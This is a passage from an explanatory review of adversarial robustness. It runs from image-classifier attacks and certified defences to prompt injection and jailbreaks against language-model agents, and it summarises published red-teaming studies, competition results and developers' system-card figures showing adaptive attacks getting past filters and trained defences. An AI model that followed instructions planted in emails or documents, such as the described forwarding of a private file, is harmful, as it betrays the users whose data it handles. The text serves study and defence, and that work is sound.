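Their longer-range prediction is much less encouraging. They expect robust accuracy to rise slowly and level off at about 90%, which is also their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best network.

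An extrapolation that long could be badly wrong, because the experiments covered only one family of networks and one dataset, and a more efficient training method would change the curve. Bartoldson and colleagues also conclude that progress depends more on better algorithms and network designs than on scale. The result is still a poor sign for larger systems, since CIFAR-10 is one of the easiest tests in the field. Zhang and colleagues, who fooled commercial systems with altered images in 2026, call visual robustness "still largely unsolved".

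### How well do people do?

The human figure of about 90% comes from a small study. AutoAttack had fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of these images and later the originals. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the altered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test would be 90.46%, compared with 73.71% for the network. The study also tested GPT-4, which would score 85.31% on the same assumption.

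Some of the altered images no longer matched their original labels. The researchers classed an altered image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most participants made the same mistake as the network. A change of 8/255 can therefore sometimes turn a tiny picture of one animal into a picture of another, contrary to the assumption behind the budget.

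Bartoldson and colleagues suggest leaving invalid images out of the test. This raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. A perfect score on the standard test is probably impossible, but that explains little of the gap between the network and people.

The comparison could be off in either direction. The participants were three researchers who knew what the study was about, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. The attack was designed to fool the network, and nobody searched for the changes that would most confuse a person, so 90.46% is not a human robust accuracy in the sense used for networks.

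### Randomized smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, a certified defence called randomized smoothing can add a guarantee to almost any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The best-known version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The guarantee works because a small change to the image barely alters the range of noisy copies that the classifier is likely to receive. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change can't shift enough votes to alter the result. The answer is certain to stay the same for every change with an L2 size below the radius R:

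> R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Ninety per cent of the area under the curve lies below about 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

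If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The worst case is a classifier that separates the two labels with a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image lies 1.28 standard deviations from that boundary, so an attacker has to move it 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 to make the vote a tie.

On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, a radius of 0.64 allows a large change to a single value but only a small change to all the values at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and an equal change to all of them has an L2 size of √150,528, or about 388, times the change to each one. The guarantee therefore covers an equal change of 0.64 / 388 = 0.00165 per value, or 0.42 of a brightness level out of 255. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same radius covers about 3 levels per value.

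The ImageNet test on RobustBench allows every value to change by up to 4 levels, which gives a maximum L2 size of about 6.1. Certifying robustness to a change that large with the same vote shares would require a σ of about 4.75. That is several times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise a photograph under that much noise.

Collecting more votes helps only a little. The defender doesn't know the true value of p_A, so they have to estimate it cautiously from a sample. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius grows to only about 1.91. There is also a small chance that the guarantee is wrong, because the sample may by chance have overrepresented that label.

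Other certified defences avoid sampling. Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could produce. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through every layer can show that no allowed change would alter the label. The ranges tend to become too wide to be useful unless the network has had special training, and the calculation needs a lot of time and memory for large networks.

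Another approach limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. It can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing, but it works with fewer network designs and often certifies robustness only to smaller input changes.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

The main objection in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) is that a certificate shows only that the label would stay the same if the input changed a little, not that the label is right. A classifier that always answered "cat" with the same confidence would earn a certificate for every image. An adversarial example can also have a certificate, and the system that receives it has no way to tell that it is adversarial.

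Defenders of certification can answer part of this criticism. Researchers normally report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are correctly labelled and certified at a given radius, so a classifier that always answered "cat" would score only 10% on CIFAR-10. If an image is correctly labelled and its certificate covers the attacker's whole budget, no attack within that budget can change the label. A certified adversarial example can therefore arise only if the original image lacked this protection or the attacker exceeded the budget.

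This answers the objection for a laboratory test but not for a working system. The operator sees only the input that arrives, without its true label or the image it came from. A large certified radius on a suspicious file is therefore no reason to trust the file. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker, because they indicate how far an input must be changed before its label can change. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

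They also point out that a certificate in one norm may give very little protection in another. Their general conversion between norms gives the same figure as the calculation for the 224 by 224 image, where an L2 radius of 0.64 became an L∞ radius of 0.42 of a brightness level. Rotating an image slightly or shifting it sideways can change many pixel values a great deal, so a certificate based on pixel changes is unlikely to cover these transformations.

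This is arguably a limit of particular certificates, and researchers keep extending the method, but each extension still depends on an exact threat model. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies it to poisoning in which the attacker changes the labels of training examples. Other researchers have certified classifiers of text-like sequences against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

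Cullen and colleagues' remaining complaints are practical. Researchers rarely compare the computing resources that different methods need on equal terms, so a company has little basis for choosing one. Randomized smoothing needs many runs of the model, but these can happen in parallel on many processors. Interval methods may need only one pass, but they use much more memory. A regular competition compares interval-style methods on the same machines but leaves out randomized smoothing. A radius of 2 also means little unless readers know how far apart the images in the dataset are, because all of them or none of them might lie within that distance of each other.

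Cullen and colleagues respond to the argument that some protection is better than none. They accept that a certificate can improve security, but worry that people will read "guaranteed" as a broader promise and neglect other precautions. Their concern is more about how people present and use certificates than about the mathematics. A correct certificate ends the cycle of broken defences within its budget, which adversarial training can't do, but the budgets are very small.

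### Why the problem persists

Researchers don't agree on why networks are so easy to fool. Salvatore and colleagues blame the huge set of images that a network confidently assigns to each class, because part of that set lies close to almost any other photograph. They call the set a perceptual manifold.

To measure the set for a given class, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network reached 90% confidence, and they repeated this up to a million times. They then calculated how many directions the resulting images varied in:

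> (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ (lambda) is the amount of variation in one direction. Two directions with equal variation give (1 + 1)² / (1² + 1²) = 2. If one has nine times as much variation as the other, the result is (9 + 1)² / (9² + 1²), or about 1.2, because the weaker direction adds little.

This method gave about 3,060 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network. For the most robust networks the figure was about 250, still far above the 10 or so for real photographs of one class. A standard ImageNet network's sets had more than 130,000 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, accepted as large a set for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

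The hypothesis predicted a link between smaller sets and greater robustness. It also predicted that random images would lie further from the smaller sets, and they did. Some images from the smallest sets of the most robust networks looked like horses, dogs or deer, while those from standard networks looked like noise.

These results have other possible explanations. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to shrink its sets, so adversarial training may have caused both the smaller sets and the greater robustness. The 90% threshold could also account for part of the difference in size. Robust networks usually assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they label correctly, while standard ones often assign more than 95%, so the threshold selects unusual images for robust networks and ordinary ones for standard networks. Real photographs are also an imperfect stand-in for human perception,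 because people recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures too.

Older explanations make different predictions. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that people can't see. Others have argued that errors are bound to lie close to most inputs when each input contains thousands of numbers, or that there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Another explanation is that learning to be robust requires much more data.

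| Explanation | What should follow | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Networks trained on similar data should share weaknesses, and removing the hidden patterns should help | Attacks often carry over between networks |
| High-dimensional inputs | Better training should help little if the image size stays the same | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 0% to 73.71% |
| Accuracy trade-off | Greater robustness should cost clean accuracy | True of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but both kinds of accuracy have risen together on CIFAR-10 since 2017 |
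| Too little data | More training images should help | Generated images have helped, but the fitted curve levels off |
| Oversized sets | Shrinking the sets should make a network more robust | The two go together across 18 networks |

CIFAR-10 scores have risen even though the images have always had 3,072 values, which counts against the strongest form of the argument that high-dimensional inputs make models vulnerable. The rise also shows that larger networks and more data can reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. That trade-off does not seem to be inherent in the task, because people still recognise most of the altered images.

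Salvatore and colleagues argue against the non-robust features explanation because robust networks shrink their sets as a whole instead of ignoring particular patterns. This is suggestive at best, since a network that stopped using thousands of hidden patterns might also end up with smaller sets.

A direct experiment would be to train networks to have smaller sets without showing them adversarial examples. If their robust accuracy rose, that would be evidence that smaller sets help make networks robust. If the networks remained just as easy to fool, the smaller sets would look more like a side effect of adversarial training.

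## Do language models and agents have the same problem?

Language models share the basic weakness of image classifiers, because anyone who can choose a model's input can search for one that makes it misbehave. Detectors and training on known attacks have failed in much the same way for both. But robustness is harder to define for text, because there is no agreed limit on how much an attacker may change the input. It is also often harder to tell whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. Developers' tests suggest that models released in 2026 resist attacks much better than those released in 2025, although attackers who can keep trying still sometimes succeed.

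### How prompt injection works

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the whole sequence to determine what to write or do next. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides this sequence into the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and data such as emails, web pages or the output of software tools. The model should follow the developer and the user, and treat the data only as information. But it receives all three parts as one sequence, and any token can influence what it does next.

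Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails, and one from a stranger contains an instruction to forward a private file. If the assistant forwards the file, the stranger has succeeded at indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material the model reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types text that overrides the developer's instructions.

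Developers train models to give some sources more authority than others. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several companies' rules, which put the system prompt near the top, the user's message lower down, and web pages, tool outputs and uploaded files at the bottom, with no authority. A model learns this ranking from examples, much as a classifier learns to assign labels, so an attacker can look for inputs where the model fails.

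A jailbreak is a related attack that tries to get a model to produce content its safety training taught it to refuse. The model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but refusal works less well against indirect prompt injection, because the user's request is legitimate and the document containing the attacker's instruction may also contain information the user needs. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often an agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, as well as how often it carries out the attacker's task.

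### What is different about text

Rando and colleagues argue that the move from image classifiers to language models has made robustness less clearly defined, harder to achieve and harder to measure. Unlike an image classifier, a general-purpose language model has no single well-defined task to secure.

Text has no natural equivalent of the small pixel changes that image researchers allow. The number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the model's answer should change, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it. Researchers therefore usually set no limit on the changes. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible passages of 50 tokens. A certificate that covered a few changed words would cover hardly any of these passages.

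It is also harder to score whether an attack on an agent succeeded. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary and the agent sends the report, the attack has succeeded. But if the user asked the agent to follow the document's instructions, sending the report is correct. A test therefore has to specify what the user wanted and which sources the system trusts.

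Many tests leave out whole kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues classified attacks by nine properties, such as whether the user can see the injected text and whether it takes effect only under some condition. They found that most of the nine benchmarks they examined covered only a small part of the range of attacks. Even with all nine combined, 13% of the possible pairings of categories had no test case.

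Attack methods have also changed, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different. Gradient attacks on text have to estimate a useful direction and then jump to a real token, which makes them slow and unreliable. One well-known method uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to choose 20 tokens. People who try different wordings often do better than these programs. A defence that survives an automated attack on text has therefore passed a weaker test than an image classifier that survives a good gradient attack.

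### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers have usually tested language model defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general attack programs not adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Type of defence | How it works | Defences tested |
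|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds text that marks the trusted instructions, repeats the user's request or discourages harmful answers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to check inputs or outputs | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that an attack should disturb | Data Sentinel, MELON |

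For each defence, the researchers chose the kinds of attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used estimated gradients. Others used reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for better ones. A search method kept a pool of attack texts and used a language model to improve the most promising ones. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

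In the original papers, attack success rates against most of the defences were close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks in its original evaluation, but the new attack got past it every time.

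The next table shows seven of the defences, each protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. The fixed attack was a standard one supplied with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack was the search method.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74.23% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75.26% |
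| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73.20% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72.16% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 58.76% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 39.18% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 57.73% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39.18% |

PIGuard and MELON both stopped every fixed attack, but most of the adaptive ones got past them. PIGuard held up best, but it reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by almost half. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to reject them would reject harmless messages too.

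The results were less one-sided for GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked on it, even without a defence. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with the Protect AI Detector. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search would also succeed against GPT-5 Mini most of the time, but they did not run one.

People did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

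The study has important limits. The automated attacks on AgentDojo covered only 80 cases, and tests of the other defences used different benchmarks, so the figures do not reliably rank all twelve. The attackers had ample computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Many real attackers would have less computing power or information. The researchers also left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them.

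*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines three defences for systems that look up documents before they answer a question. The attacker plants documents with false claims. One layer screens new documents, another ranks them by trustworthiness, and the last compares answers from three language models. Together they reduced the success rate of a known attack from 79% to 1%. However, combining defences may not help if they share a weakness.

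The researchers then changed only the formatting of the planted documents. All 500 got past the first layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% when there was no defence. The other layers gave little protection because they relied on the same planted documents. The three language models often agreed because they had all read the same false claim.

### Does retraining on more attacks help?

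Training defences have failed in much the same way as adversarial training for images, which also gave little protection when the attacks used in training were weak. Developers of language models now use automated attackers to generate many training examples. He and colleagues tested whether an attacker that finds more successful attacks also produces a more robust model.

Researchers used two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B. Each tool attacked a model on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers saved every attack that worked. They then retrained the model on each set of saved attacks in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy recorded actions from tasks without an attack. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the tasks itself and earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

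The retrained models then faced three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The table shows how many of those tasks the most successful attack worked on.

| Model and retraining method | Attacks collected by RL-Hammer | Attacks collected by PISmith | Tasks hijacked after RL-Hammer training | Tasks hijacked after PISmith training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
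| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. This is weak evidence that more attacks make training worse. Two of the three differences are only one or two tasks, and the two Llama-8B collections were almost the same size. The largest difference is eight of the 40 tasks, or 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 points. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. The researchers picked them because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

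The results do undermine the assumption that a longer list of successful attacks always produces a better defence. He and colleagues suggest that the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's designers had found that their tool could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

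To test the explanation, the researchers used language models to sort the attacks by technique and score how well each tool's collection, as it grew, accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks. The scores for both tools soon stopped rising. But the researchers had not compared the scoring model's judgements with people's, and they do not claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

Retraining also made the agents less useful. Llama-8B completed 40.21% of ordinary tasks before fine-tuning on the RL-Hammer attacks and only 15.46% afterward. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned models learned to abandon a task when they read anything that resembled an instruction.

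PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards an attack tool for finding successful attacks that use a new technique. It also gives the model more detailed feedback during retraining. With around 250 attempts per task, attackers succeeded on 0% to 10% of the same 40 tasks, depending on the model. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after this training, up from 61.86%. The attackers used a language model with only 4 billion parameters, so attackers with a stronger model might succeed more often. No independent group has published a test of PIPETTE yet, and the history of earlier defences is a reason to wait for one.

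### Public competitions

Competitions give a broader picture because they attract many attackers with different ideas. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs the largest ones for agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a challenge held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants tried to make anonymous agents with simulated tools carry out specific harmful actions. They could chat with the agents directly or hide instructions in material the agents read.

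A later competition concentrated on hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives these totals for 13 models and 37 kinds of harmful behaviour:

| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | 464 |
| Attempts | 271,588 |
| Attacks submitted for judging | 67,634 |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 |

About 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions were confirmed successes. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, so the submissions were a selected group. Nobody judged the other attempts, some of which may also have worked. Most of the models ran without the extended reasoning they can use before answering, which may have affected the results.

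Damianakis and Psounis found a similarly low rate in two earlier competitions, where about 2% of distinct submissions succeeded. These averages include attempts by beginners and people trying out bad ideas, so they measure the crowd's effort per success and are a poor estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve with time.

The competition has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 and describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for indirect prompt injections against agent software in real use. Regular rounds help with a weakness of fixed benchmarks, because participants can develop new attacks for new models.

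### What developers report

Developers usually publish their own test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. One benchmark used in 2026 measures resistance to indirect prompt injection. Anthropic built it with Gray Swan and the UK and US government institutes that evaluate AI. According to TechFeed, it consists of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, software tools and control of a computer screen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, a model Anthropic released in July 2026.

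| Model | At least one success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With one attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published these figures about its own models and its competitors', though outside partners helped build the test.

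OpenAI's newer flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, also did well in its developer's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. These are averages per query under attacks from OpenAI's own automated system. OpenAI uses the same general approach to train the model, so the model may do worse against an attacker with different methods.

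The 0.21% for Astra and the 0.2% for Opus 5 don't show which model is safer, because the attacks and tasks were different. Results vary greatly between tests even for one model. Opus 4.8 failed 0.5% of the time on the shared benchmark, but VentureBeat reports a failure rate of 7.03% for single attempts when Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool targeted the model while it was working as a coding agent. Extra safeguards outside the model reduced that to 2.09%. When professional testers attacked the model while it was working as a web-browsing agent, the rate before safeguards was about 31%.

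Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A perfect score on a sample of that size is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios.

### Why a low rate is not safety

An attacker can often try more than once. If every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

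> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. At a 0.2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 18% over 100 attempts and 86% over 1,000.

Real attempts are seldom independent. The next table compares the formula's predictions with testers' results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat took the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, and they are for an agent that operates a computer screen without extra safeguards.

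| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The actual rates are lower because some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance per attempt on half of all tasks and no chance on the rest. The average rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only about 43% of the tasks, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%. In the extreme case, an attack always works on 1% of tasks and never on the others, so further attempts gain nothing. The search by Nasr and colleagues showed a similar pattern. It could make up to 800 queries per case, but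 its success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after every failed attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is over 99%. The reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel behaved somewhat like this. Its early attempts all failed, but then it found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them. Tests that only repeat prepared attacks miss this kind of learning.

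A different problem arises when an attacker sends the same message to 10,000 people's assistants, all running the same model. If the message fails on one assistant, it will probably fail on most of the others, so the extra copies add little to the chance of a first success, but a message that works on one may work on thousands. An average attack success rate of 0.2% could mean about 20 victims in every campaign, or no victims in most campaigns and a great many in a few.

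### Has attack become more expensive?

There is good evidence that language models have become harder to attack. The best Claude model's failure rate within 15 attempts fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. OpenAI has retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time, and Anthropic replaced its previous benchmark with Gray Swan's for much the same reason. Rando and colleagues' complaint that progress is hard to track does not imply that recent models are as easy to attack as their predecessors.

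Added defences can also slow an attacker down. When the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. For GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the median from 58 to 110. An extra 50 queries may matter very little to a determined attacker who can automate them, but they could be a serious obstacle to someone who must send each attempt in a separate email.

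Defences had mixed results in the same study's human competition. On one task, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. On another, the share against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. Each result comes from a single task, and participants put different amounts of effort into each task, so PromptGuard probably did not make the model easier to attack. The results still show that adding a defence does not reliably make attacks harder.

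Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and many real attacks may be unsophisticated. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 prompt injections, or about one in 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement showing that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. An agent that ignores common injections is safer on the open web than one that doesn't, even though OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

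The benefit depends on how the agent is used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer screen with its safeguards on, its failure rate was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

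## What do practitioners believe about attacks and defences?

Practitioners here are people who build or run machine learning systems at work but do not specialise in attacks on them. They often decide what data a model receives, what its output can trigger and which safeguards it has. In studies published between 2020 and 2022, practitioners often said that security mattered, but few knew much about attacks on models. Many doubted that anyone would attack their system or believed they already had some protection. None of the studies tested whether that protection worked.

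### Who took part

Much of the evidence comes from two interview studies and two surveys. *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews that Microsoft researchers held at 28 organisations. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) describes an online survey of practitioners. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) combines interviews with drawing tasks. Several of the same researchers then ran a larger survey, reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022).

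| Study | Participants | How the researchers chose or found them |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | A developer and a security specialist, sometimes the same person, at each of 28 organisations | Organisations with fairly mature machine learning projects, but no start-ups |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 practitioners, mostly in Europe, surveyed from July to October 2020 | Social media, institutional websites, and groups on Reddit and LinkedIn |
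| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees | Start-up databases, personal contacts, email and LinkedIn |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries, mostly in Europe and the United States | Personal contacts and direct messages in online communities |

### How much do they know about attacks?

All 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that the security of their AI systems was important to their business. Only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst considered attacks on models "futuristic" compared with the fake emails and malware the organisation already faced.

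Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The introduction to the same paper gives 25 of 28, but 22 of 25 is better supported because it matches the detailed results and excludes three government organisations that did not answer the question satisfactorily.

Boenisch and colleagues asked participants about four attacks, including evasion and poisoning. They explained each one briefly, so that nobody would mark an attack as unknown just because its name was unfamiliar. Even so, 24% of participants had heard of none of the four.

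The researchers also calculated an awareness score from participants' familiarity with attacks and protective methods. The least aware participant scored 0, the most aware scored 1, and the median was 0.39. The researchers describe awareness as low, but the 24% figure is better evidence of this than the score, which can't establish it alone because a group made up entirely of experts could have the same median.

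About two thirds of the participants said that securing their models was important or very important. Their awareness scores were almost unrelated to this opinion (a correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Awareness was more strongly correlated with years of working with machine learning (0.36).

People can know machine learning well without knowing how to attack it. Participants in the study by Bieringer and colleagues averaged 6.6 out of 8 on a general machine learning quiz, where guessing would average 2.7. Most had heard of the most common attacks, but only one claimed to know any attack well enough to write down the mathematics.

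In the larger survey, 82% of participants said they knew about machine learning and 29% said they knew about adversarial machine learning. Grosse and colleagues found that this second group was more concerned about attacks and had more protective measures in place. Learning about attacks may make people worry, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read about them.

Concern is also an imperfect measure of understanding. The survey included an invented attack in which training data would delete a model that nobody had trained yet. Overall, participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

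### Which attacks worry them?

Research on adversarial machine learning has focused on evasion, but practitioners have tended to worry more about poisoning and model theft. Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which attack would affect it most.

| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Recovering private training data from the model | 4 |
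| Planting a hidden trigger in the model | 4 |
| Working out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

These choices add up to 29, but each of the 28 organisations could choose only one, so at least one count must be wrong. The error is too small to affect the main result.

The researchers suggest that the concern about poisoning may stem from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and began posting abusive messages within a day. A financial technology company mentioned Tay when describing its fear of making inappropriate recommendations to customers. None of the organisations made cars or drones, which may explain why few ranked physical adversarial examples high among their concerns.

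Grosse and colleagues also found that poisoning worried participants most. But before describing any attacks, they had asked participants about the most pressing security challenges in their work. Only 21 of the concerns raised directly involved adversarial machine learning, while 35 involved ordinary security and 52 involved data, such as leaks or the difficulty of sharing it safely.

Participants' experience helps explain these priorities. Twenty-four of the 139, or 17%, said that someone or something had got around an AI system they worked with. Only five described clear cases of evasion or poisoning. In one case, job applicants had flooded a recruitment system to improve their chances. In another, workers who labelled training data for a partner company had delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared automation would replace them. Two participants reported that self-driving vehicles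 had misread images, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

A cybersecurity practitioner interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues had seen more deliberate cases, in which criminals exploited gaps in AI systems to commit partly automated fraud. The participant thought these criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

### Confusing attacks on models with ordinary security

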